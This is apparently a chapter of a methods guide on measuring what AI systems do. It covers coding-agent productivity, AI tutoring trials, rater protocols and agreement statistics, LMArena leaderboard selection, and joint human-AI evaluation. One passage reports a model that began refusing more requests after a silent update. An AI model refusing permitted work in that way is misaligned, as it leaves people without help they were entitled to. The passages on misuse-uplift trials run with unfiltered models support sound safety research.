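Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, show how much the choice of measure matters on a larger scale. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate these combined effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

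| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that people still have to review the changes and decide what to release, and that extra code can't easily replace this work. They express this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that code and human effort are useless except in fixed proportions. Suppose that code X and human effort H contribute equally to a finished product Q. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

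Q = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises Q by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because human effort becomes the constraint. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights produce a ceiling.

The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. Developers weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so some might have adopted one just before a busy period, which would make the agent look more productive than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their estimate for autocomplete with evidence from field experiments. These checks make the busy-period explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

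Counting releases doesn't measure how useful the software is. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications overall in four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new applications in the first three months after release. The extra applications may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where gains could be larger or smaller.

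Studies also differ on which programmers benefit. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research with data to the end of 2024, in which only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI for more of their code. Both findings may be right, because an experienced programmer can be inactive on GitHub. A manager therefore can't tell from either finding whether junior staff will benefit.

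### AI tutors that help and AI tutors that harm

In education, changing the setting can reverse AI's effect. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini in some of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. *One Click Away* covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used the practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial sessions.

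Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested an AI tutor built into courses with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a much shorter experiment at the University of Nottingham, in which 572 students studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes, some with ChatGPT.

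| Setting | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Independently designed mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Mathematics achievement over a school year | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| 19 universities | Mostly supervised exams on paper | +0.32 |
| Nottingham | Exam without AI | +0.04, or −0.12 with advice on using AI (neither differs from the control group) |
| One large US university | Final grades, among sections of the same course | −0.37 |

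An effect of +0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and one of −0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th.

The most plausible reason for the split is what the AI replaced. In Sierra Leone, it was part of a lesson that a teacher had planned. At the US university, participation in the online course system fell by 0.90 SD, so students with the tutor may have skipped other activities that would have taught them more. The studies also measured different outcomes. Final grades usually include coursework, some of which students in either group could have done with a public chatbot. The trial at 19 universities used exams in which students could not use AI, and scores that instructors had not curved. A curve that gives every class the same average would hide any effect on a whole class.

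The negative result is also less certain than it looks from the headline figure. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.29 SD, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, the working paper on the same trial, reports only the −0.37. Comparing sections of the same course is fairer, but it uses less of the data. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the trial with another study by the same researcher, in which a little AI-powered practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers in mathematics. Because the two studies share a researcher, a difference in competence or attitude is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

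The choice of comparison matters here as much as it did for the welfare office. The gains in Tennessee resemble those from Khan Academy's ordinary practice exercises, so the AI tutor may have added little. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and with no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. It found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors. The uplift from AI was therefore close to zero relative to a human tutor, but the result is encouraging for students who can't afford one.

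The figures for Sierra Leone show how a secondary analysis can mislead. Google reports that reaching 12 hours of use raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations (SD). This is roughly the overall effect of 0.26 SD divided by the 69% of students who reached 12 hours, which assumes that students who used Gemini for less than 12 hours, even 11, gained nothing from it. Google's estimate of 0.016 SD per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, if every hour adds the same amount. The overall effect doesn't depend on either assumption, so it is the figure to quote. It rose by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation of initial mathematical skill, so a student one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

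### What practitioners find difficult

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running such studies, out of 53 they had contacted. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. The paper identifies nine challenges from the interviews and lists remedies that the practitioners proposed, which nobody has yet compared in practice.

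Comparing Y(1) with Y(0) assumes that "with the AI" means the same thing throughout the study, but it often doesn't. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests even though its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The classrooms in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three.

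If a model is updated during a study and everyone in the treatment group gets the update at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result applies to a changing product. If some people get the update earlier than others, it also becomes unclear what the treatment was. The proposed remedy is for providers to keep a labeled version of the model fixed for the whole study. Researchers then depend on the provider's cooperation, and they may publish a precise result about a model that nobody uses anymore. Google deliberately let the classrooms in its study use the latest version, as any classroom would.

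Even with a fixed version, it is hard to apply the result to other models and later years. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trials with forecasting and scenario analysis when a decision can't wait for a new trial. This is quicker but relies more on judgment.

Control groups present two further challenges. Researchers must decide what people without the AI system may use, and then they must stop them from using more. The first is harder than it sounds, since programmers had automatic code completion long before language models. As for the second, suppose that a share a of the treatment group and a share c of the control group use AI, and that use has the same effect on everyone. Then

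measured difference = (a − c) × effect of use.

If 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use the AI, a true effect of 10 points will be measured as 6. People in the control group can also learn methods from friends who have the AI, and logs of their own use would not show this.

Practitioners suggest agreeing on definitions of common control conditions, restricting laptops, blocking websites, using separate rooms, and offering an amnesty after the study to people who admit to breaking the rules. Active Site used restricted laptops and blocked AI sites, and only 4 of the 76 people in its control group reported occasional AI use. Such controls require staff and a supervised site, and they make the setting less like ordinary work. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

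Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to benefit little at first and much more after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, balance it between the groups, or train everyone. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Training narrows the differences, but it makes participants less like untrained users, and four hours can't replace months of practice.

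Recruiting the right people can be impossible. Nobody can recruit actual attackers for a study of misuse, and one researcher settled for law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. When a company releases a product in stages, researchers can avoid recruiting by comparing customers who already have it with those still waiting. This works only if the company cooperates and the order of release is unrelated to customers' ability or interest.

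Participants can see whether they have an AI system, so their expectations can also affect the results. Researchers can hide group assignments from the people who score the results, as Active Site did, but this doesn't remove the participants' own confidence or disappointment. These expectations are part of the effect if the claim is about real use, but they distort the result if the claim is about what the model can do.

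The last two challenges concern what the study measures and what its readers learn about it. A misuse study can test only a few of many routes, and finding no uplift on one does not rule it out on the others. Practitioners propose shared libraries of realistic tasks, several measures per study, and scores for partial progress. Active Site's step-by-step scores showed progress that its count of completed tasks did not capture. But using more measures creates more chances of a false positive, and a higher score for partial progress does not mean that a participant completed the task. A shared library would also become outdated, as any benchmark does.

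Poor documentation can make even a good measure useless. One interviewee complained that AI companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something at length. Where secrecy is justified, practitioners suggest giving full details to vetted readers and a summary to the public, which then has to trust those readers. Advisers would help decide what is too dangerous to publish.

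### Why trials and benchmarks disagree

The Active Site trial and the virology benchmark may disagree less than they seem to, since a 1.42-fold benefit would have been hard to detect in a trial of that size. But people also did different work in each. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions, so they had already noticed what mattered and put it in technical terms. A novice has to do this alone and then recognize a wrong answer. On the task that required analyzing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong details. Participants who used them requested their first materials sooner than those who didn't, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

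A real gain on one task can also barely change the share of people who complete every task. Suppose people have chances of 55%, 30% and 40% of succeeding at three tasks, and success at each is independent of the others. About 6.6% of people would complete all three. If AI raises the first chance to 69%, as it may have done for growing cells, the share rises only to 8.3%. A trial with 76 people in each group is unlikely to detect that increase.

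Benchmark results sometimes differ from the results of trials with people because the two use different standards for finished work. METR had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks from its developer trial, but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count those tasks as solved, but a developer would still have to finish them.

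A trial may also understate what practiced users could achieve. Active Site's participants could not use the models outside their sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help show what went wrong. Other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because usage was not randomized and people who were stuck may have asked more questions.

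Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere: participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and used models without the filters that block dangerous requests. METR concludes in its post on the trial that nobody yet knows whether such studies overestimate or underestimate the real effect. All the models in the trial are more than a year old, so neither its modest estimate nor its upper limit applies to current models.

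Researchers could test whether lack of practice explains the original trial's result. They could give half of the participants several weeks of practice with AI on unrelated laboratory problems, then randomly assign access to AI within both halves. If access helped the practiced half much more, the original result reflected participants' inexperience as well as the models. If it helped both halves equally little, the models' advice or the physical work was more likely the limit. Such a trial would need many more people, because a difference between two effects is harder to detect than a single effect. An office that wants to introduce an assistant next month should look at the results for people without practice, while a developer that plans to keep a model available for years should give more weight to the results for people who have learned to use it.

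## How to specify an evaluation by human raters

Caseworkers can grade the assistant's replies for accuracy and clarity, so the office doesn't need a trial to assess those qualities. The grades will depend on many small decisions, such as whether the caseworkers may look up the rules.

Researchers often leave such decisions out of their papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by AI models, all from major language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025. It counts a detail as reported even if a paper mentions it only vaguely.

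| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged (such as accuracy) | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Power calculation for the number of items | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details on the full list. Papers most often used three raters, and the median number of items was 170. These numbers apparently came more from habit than from calculation.

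### The choices in a rating protocol

Suppose the office wants to compare two assistants, A and B, by having people grade their replies to the same questions. It first has to decide who should grade them. Caseworkers can tell whether a reply follows the rules, but they may find "countable unearned income" clear when most applicants wouldn't. The office could ask caseworkers to grade accuracy and former applicants to grade clarity. It should record who the raters were, not just that they were "experts". For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and others asked authors for details of their raters, and some "expert annotators" turned out to be graduate students or colleagues.

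Training covers the instructions, any practice items and the feedback on them. Mei and colleagues describe theirs well. The people who coded the papers trained for three weeks, first coding ten papers independently, then discussing their differences with the lead authors, then coding five more. The record should also include pay, because it affects effort. A caseworker paid per reply, rather than by the hour, earns more by reading faster.

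The office should next decide what the raters see. Someone who sees only the reply can judge its tone but can't tell whether it answers the applicant's question, and someone without the policy manual may accept a mistake that is stated confidently. The wording of the question matters just as much. If the office asks "Is this a good reply?", caseworkers will each weigh accuracy against clarity in their own way, so it should ask about accuracy and clarity separately and give an example for every point on the scale.

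The office should also hide which assistant wrote which reply and randomize which reply appears on the left. If caseworkers looking at two equally good replies choose the left-hand one 55% of the time, and A's reply is always on the left, A will win 55% of those comparisons because of its position.

Who grades which replies can have a larger effect. Suppose A and B are equally good, but one caseworker's grades average 4 on a five-point scale and another's average 3. If the lenient caseworker grades 80 of A's 100 replies and 20 of B's, and the strict one grades the rest, A averages 3.8 and B averages 3.2. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. It simulated many small studies from these ratings and calculated how often a second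 study would agree with the direction of every significant difference in the first. The paper strongly recommends that the same rater grade all the systems' outputs for a given input, and also recommends dividing the work equally among raters.

Riley and colleagues recommend, less firmly, standardizing the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This would remove the false gap between A and B. But if one caseworker happened to receive better replies, it would also remove part of a real difference, so it is safer to allocate the replies fairly than to correct the scores later.

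The last choice is how to combine the ratings. If A always gets a 4, and B gets a 5 half the time and a 2 the other half, A has the higher average (4.0 against 3.5), but B wins if the office counts only top marks. A real case comes from Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Two raters checked scientific definitions written by three systems for errors, and another team later repeated the experiment with two new raters. The table gives the percentage of definitions that count as wrong:

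| Rule | Study | SVM | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters must find an error | Original | 16% | 33% | 67% |
| Both raters must find an error | Repeat | 57% | 51% | 54% |
| One rater is enough | Original | 38% | 52% | 86% |
| One rater is enough | Repeat | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In the original study, changing the rule more than doubles the error rate of the SVM system but doesn't change the order of the three systems. With different raters, SVM goes from clearly the best to slightly the worst under one rule, and all three systems tie under the other.

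### Agreement beyond chance

A study with two raters per item can at least show how far they agreed. The plain percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because two people who say "safe" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the labels as often as now but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 replies:

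| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 45 | 5 |
| Both say "safe" | 35 | 85 |
| Only the first rater says "harmful" | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "harmful" | 10 | 5 |

In Set 1, the raters agree on 80 replies, so p_o is 0.80. Each says "harmful" 55 times and "safe" 45 times. By chance they would agree on

p_e = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505,

which gives κ = (0.80 − 0.505) / 0.495, or about 0.60.

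In Set 2, the raters agree on 90 replies. Each labels only 10 replies "harmful", so p_e rises to 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Raw agreement is 10 points higher than before, but kappa is lower.

The lower figure makes sense if the purpose is to find harmful replies. In Set 2, at least one rater called 15 replies harmful, and the two agreed on only 5 of them. The share of harmful replies is 5% if both raters must agree and 15% if one is enough. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so a fixed minimum is risky. The same raters could meet it on a sample with many harmful replies and miss it on one with few. Publishing the four counts is better, because readers can calculate the other figures from them.

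In Mei and colleagues' own work, raters answering yes-or-no questions about the papers reached 81% agreement with a kappa of 0.51, which implies that they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance. Oddly, the sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template gives different figures for their yes-or-no questions, 73% and 0.54.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. If four caseworkers each grade some of the replies, so that different items have different raters or gaps, the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

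α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5, while ordinary kappa treats the two cases alike. The protocol has to specify the distance, because a different one gives a different alpha. Fleiss's kappa, another common measure, handles several raters, but in its standard form it needs the same number of ratings for every item and ignores distance.

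### Disagreement as error or as information

Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear, that the raters were careless, or that the raters understood the question but hold different values. The safety-benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed were divided on this.

Two benchmark developers saw disagreement among raters as an obstacle to a valid test. One had built a benchmark on mental health, where even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful, and held repeated training sessions and group discussions with the experts before several rounds of labeling. The other, who had more than ten years' experience, called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity" and had found poor agreement even in much-cited image benchmarks, where the right answer should be obvious.

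A third developer regarded safety as subjective and wanted a test to cover the full range of views. People in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind, so a benchmark that requires them to agree must leave some of them out.

The first position is stronger where an outside authority settles the question. If two caseworkers disagree about whether a cash gift counts as income, at least one of them has misread the rules, and training should help. No such rules determine whether a reply sounds condescending. Training could still get raters to agree, but their agreement would then partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the training material. Group discussion has a similar problem, because a confident colleague can persuade the others. Researchers should record the ratings and the level of agreement before any discussion.

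A few checks help to separate error from a difference in values. If a caseworker grades the same 20 replies again two weeks later and changes half the grades, the caseworker is inconsistent, and a difference in values doesn't explain the changes. If each person is consistent but former applicants object to replies that caseworkers accept, the disagreement probably reflects a difference between the two groups. If a clearer instruction removes most of the disagreement, the original wording caused most of it.

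The usual rule, majority vote, discards information about how much raters agree. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that two comments can have the same majority label even though raters agree much more on one than the other. For example, a reply that 6 of 10 raters call disrespectful gets the same label as one that all 10 do. Some test makers go further and drop the contested items, so a model's score applies only to the easy cases. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, of which 94% acknowledged uncertainty about their labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases.

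Some datasets keep every rating. In DICES 350, each of 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. D3code has judgments of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries. Researchers can compute a majority label from separate ratings but can't recover the ratings from the label, so the office should keep the separate ratings whichever side of the dispute it takes.

### More items or more raters per item

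Collecting more ratings costs more than keeping all the ones already collected. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the office could have one caseworker grade each of 1,000 replies or ten caseworkers grade each of 100 replies.

If the office wants only the average share of acceptable replies, the formula for generalized accuracy applies, with K ratings of each of N replies in place of repeated tries:

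standard error = √((B + W/K) / N).

Suppose caseworkers find 80% of replies acceptable, with B (the variance between replies) at 0.10 and W (the variance between ratings of the same reply) at 0.06:

| Ratings per reply | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.3 points |

Rating the same reply again reduces only W/K, while rating a new reply reduces both parts. So for a plain average, one rating per reply always gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget, however much raters disagree. Riley and colleagues give the same advice based on their translation data, but warn that it may not suit other tasks.

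Other recent work instead recommends collecting more ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that, for every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough to compare two models on at least one measure while accounting for human disagreement. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even the rare test sets that keep several ratings per item have too few. According to a 2024 version of that paper, collecting up to 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible at a fixed budget.

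The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average score. The others compare a model's answers with people's answers on each item, which requires a good estimate of what people think about that item. If 60% of all possible raters would call a reply harmful, a majority of three raters will call it safe about 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters will do so about 15% of the time. A measure that uses the exact split, such as 60 to 40, needs many raters for the same reason.

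A study with one rating per item still needs more than one rater. The formula assumes that each rating comes from a different person, but in practice a few people each grade many items, and a strict caseworker is strict on all of them. If caseworkers typically differ from the average by 5 points, a study with four of them has an extra uncertainty of 5/√4, or 2.5 points, however many replies they read.

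Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They simulated two models from real ratings, one that answered like the human raters and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and asked how many ratings it takes to tell them apart. In one dataset of online comments, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. There, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but it took 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch with its own raters. Researchers can make this correction only if the dataset gives each rater a lasting identifier, and many datasets don't.

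In that work, several measures that use the full split of opinion could separate the models on DICES with only 1,000 ratings, 100 for each of ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a large simulated difference, but ten conversations can't represent everything that people ask a chatbot. An office that wants to cover a wide range of requests and also measure the split of opinion could collect one or two ratings on most of its replies and perhaps 20 on a smaller random sample.

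### Pairwise comparison

Many raters find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to choose between a 3 and a 4. This also avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters, since each caseworker compares both replies by the same standard. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each system a positive strength s and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

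Suppose caseworkers prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to a third assistant, C, in 75 of 100. Then s_A / s_B is 60/40, or 1.5, and s_B / s_C is 75/25, or 3. A is therefore 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times as strong as C, and the model predicts that caseworkers will prefer A to C in 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, of comparisons, even though nobody has compared the two.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, where the gap between two systems is 400 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their strengths. On this scale, A is 70 points ahead of B and 261 ahead of C. The 55% left-hand bias mentioned earlier would equal a gap of about 35 points.

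The prediction assumes that one number describes each assistant. If the office compares A with C directly and A wins only 60 times in 100, the assumption has failed. Caseworkers may have compared A and B mainly on accuracy, where those two differ, but preferred C's friendlier tone when they saw it next to A's. The ranking is also relative, so A could be 261 points ahead of C and still get a third of the rules wrong.

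### What open voting leaves unspecified

LMArena, a public website that ranks chatbots, applies this method on a very large scale. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so the blinding is good, and the method for calculating the rankings is public. But nobody chooses the raters, trains them, tells them what "better" means, or checks whether they know the right answer to their own question.

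The mix of questions can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 65% of votes against model B on programming questions and 35% on questions about public benefits. If 70% of votes concern programming, A wins 56% overall and leads by 42 rating points. If 70% concern benefits, A wins 44% and trails by 42, though neither model has changed. LMArena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of question, which helps, but the voters within each are still whoever chose to vote.

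Visitors also tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. LMArena's operators therefore added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, to estimate how the models would rank if their answers were similar in length and format. This correction makes sense if formatting is only decoration, but if a list makes an answer easier to follow, the correction removes some of what visitors were right to reward.

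The main criticism of LMArena in 2025 was about how companies used it. In April, Meta announced a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked far lower. That same month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch, and that companies could choose which results to make public. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a company can use to tune its models to voters' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

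Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even when the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors, that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more models. They also said it makes no sense to publish scores for models that people can't use.

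This reply is partly convincing. The luck disappears if LMArena counts only votes cast after a model's release, and testing variants on users is an ordinary way to improve a product. But readers still need to know how many variants a company tried, because the winner may be the one that best suits LMArena's voters. Similarly, researchers must register drug trials in advance so that they can't publish only the successful ones.

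### What happened when researchers repeated published evaluations

A small study with chosen raters should be easier to repeat than an open vote, but papers often leave out information needed to repeat one. The ReproHum project set out to test how repeatable such studies are in language research. For its first results, Belz, Thomson and colleagues started with 177 papers and dropped unsuitable ones, including any that needed very specialized raters or more than about $2,000 in payments. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had enough public information to be repeated.

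The team then wrote to the authors. It received replies for 39% of the papers, but many who replied could not help, most often because a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. The team obtained complete information on 20 experiments from 15 of the 116 papers (13%). It chose six experiments to repeat and found faults in five. In the experiments it examined, authors had published wrong figures, failed to randomize the order of items as they had intended, or relied on a preferred rater when combining judgments. One study used attention checks on only some of its raters, and it barred those who failed from further work but kept their earlier work.

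The project could not repeat most evaluations faithfully, so it instead filled the gaps in each protocol, corrected the errors, and asked two laboratories to run the same version. The 2025 report lists 26 evaluations with at least one repeat. It measures how much a system's score varies between the original and the repeats as a percentage of the average score, with a correction for small samples. It rates values up to about 10% as good and those above about 30% as poor, which makes 8 of the evaluations good, 13 medium and 5 poor.

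In three of the repeated evaluations, raters judged whether a rewritten sentence kept its original meaning. In one, six raters moved a slider from 0 to 100. The system that scored highest in the original study came last in the repeat, and only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, slightly fewer than random ranking would give. In the other two, raters chose which of two sentences was closer in meaning to the original. Two laboratories repeated one of these two evaluations with 120 raters each, and both ranked every pair of systems in the same order as the original study. The second evaluation also gave similar results when repeated, with a variation of about 6 across the original and two repeats.

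The wider results show a similar pattern. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a variation below 23. The average variation was 16 for comparisons between systems and 23 for direct ratings, and most of the best results came from evaluations with at most three possible answers. But the studies are few and differ in other respects, so they can't show that switching from a slider to a choice would have improved the result of the first experiment. Some of the contrast may also come from the measure itself, because a percentage of the average becomes very large when the average is close to zero. The two worst results came from studies in which raters counted facts or redundancies in a text.

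Repeating an evaluation with human raters can produce different scores but the same ranking. In a study of questions generated for children's stories, five raters judged readability on a five-point scale. All three sets of questions scored lower in the repeat, one falling from 4.08 to 3.14, but their order stayed the same. If the office borrows a published protocol, it shouldn't expect to match the published average, and it should include a set of replies of known quality so that it can compare its own raters with the original ones.

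### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

The project's main practical tool is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for recording everything that someone would need to repeat such a study. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the current version. Its five sections cover:

- where to find the paper, the data and the contact person;
- the systems under evaluation, with their inputs, outputs and languages;
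- the sample of outputs, the raters and the design of the experiment;
- each quality that the raters judge, with its definition, question and scale;
- ethics.

To answer the questions, researchers must give the statistical power of the sample and explain how they selected the outputs. They also record whether the raters were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any researcher was also a rater. They link to a copy of the screen that raters saw, and say whether raters had to finish in one sitting and whether they could ask questions. An earlier version of the questions combined several of these points into one question, which made it easy to answer one point and skip the rest.

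For each quality, the form records both the name that raters saw and a standard name from a shared list, because two studies of "fluency" may have measured different things. It has separate questions about agreement between raters and each rater's consistency with their own earlier judgments.

Ideally, researchers complete the form and register it publicly before they collect any ratings, so that they can't choose the aggregation rule after seeing which one favors their system. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reproduces 20 questions from the form's first version as a shorter starting point and notes that researchers can answer most of the form in advance.

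A completed form can still be too vague. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues found that authors often believed they had covered every point when their descriptions still allowed several readings. They suggest having an outsider fill in the form from the paper and note where they get stuck. The welfare office could do this before grading starts by asking a caseworker in another county to grade ten replies using only its protocol.

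## How to specify a task that people and AI do together

A caseworker in another county can use a written protocol to grade ten replies because the replies already exist. Nobody can write out an applicant's conversation with the assistant in advance, so the office has to specify the conditions for that conversation.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning researchers should make more use of evaluations in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. They call these centaur evaluations, but this section uses the plainer term "joint evaluation." A joint evaluation scores the person and the system as one unit, whereas a trial with participants usually measures the effect of access to an AI system. Ideally, another team can repeat a joint evaluation with another model.

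### The human, the interface, the scoring and the transcripts

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three required components and an optional one, and describes each in a line or two. The last column below adds what a second team would need to know to repeat the welfare office's test.

| Component | What it covers | Details for the welfare office |
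|---|---|---|
| Human | Who takes part and what training they may have | Recruitment, pay, language, experience with benefit forms and chatbots, length and content of any training |
| Interface | What the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit work | Screens, documents each side can open, whether the assistant can type in the form, what other help people may use |
| Scoring | How to score results, including limits on time and tokens | Right answer for every field, credit for partly correct forms, time limit, treatment of people who give up |
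| Transcripts (optional) | Records of the interaction | Whether the log includes edits and pauses as well as messages, who may read it, how the office removes personal details |

Participants can come from a crowd-work site, or each team can recruit its own. If teams recruit their own, the ranking of assistants will partly reflect differences between the participants.

The list leaves out the task and the AI system, perhaps because the system changes from one run to the next, but both need to be specified with the same care. Xuan and colleagues would have the office record the system's memory, tools and retrieval along with the model's name. For the task, the office could give every participant the same fictional household, with payslips, a lease and medical bills, so that everyone works toward the same known answer. However, real applicants know their own circumstances better than participants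 would know an invented family's.

The office should probably require transcripts. If a second team had only the finished forms and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether its applicants had asked different questions or the assistant had given different answers.

### Computing power and human time

Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow a production function from economics, where output depends on capital and labor:

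Y = f(K, L).

K is the computing budget, for example in tokens, L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is performance on the task. Each model has its own f. An evaluator should measure three values of it:

- f(0, L), the person alone;
- f(K, 0), the AI system alone;
- f(K, L), the two together.

These give two gains:

gain for the person = f(K, L) − f(0, L)

gain for the AI system = f(K, L) − f(K, 0).

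Uplift usually means the person's gain, which is how much better the person does with the AI system than alone. The AI system's gain is how much better it does with the person than alone. Suppose applicants working alone submit correct forms 50% of the time, the assistant working alone from their documents does so 70% of the time, and the two together do so 65% of the time. The applicants' gain is 15 points, but the assistant's is −5. An office that measured only the applicants' gain would not notice that their involvement had made the result worse.

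The marginal value of an input is how much performance changes with a little more of it, written ∂f/∂L for a minute of human time and ∂f/∂K for a token. Suppose the 65% came from 30 minutes and 20,000 tokens. If ten more minutes would raise it to 69%, each extra minute adds 0.4 points. If 20,000 more tokens would raise it to 67%, each extra thousand tokens add 0.1 points. With an applicant's time valued at $0.50 a minute and tokens at $0.01 per thousand, one more point costs $1.25 in time or $0.10 in tokens. The office should spend more on computing first, until the benefit of extra tokens falls.

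These values hold only near the starting point. Measuring them also takes many more participants, since combining three time limits with three token budgets makes nine conditions. The evaluator also has to set the budgets because, as in the Active Site trial, people who are stuck may use the AI more.

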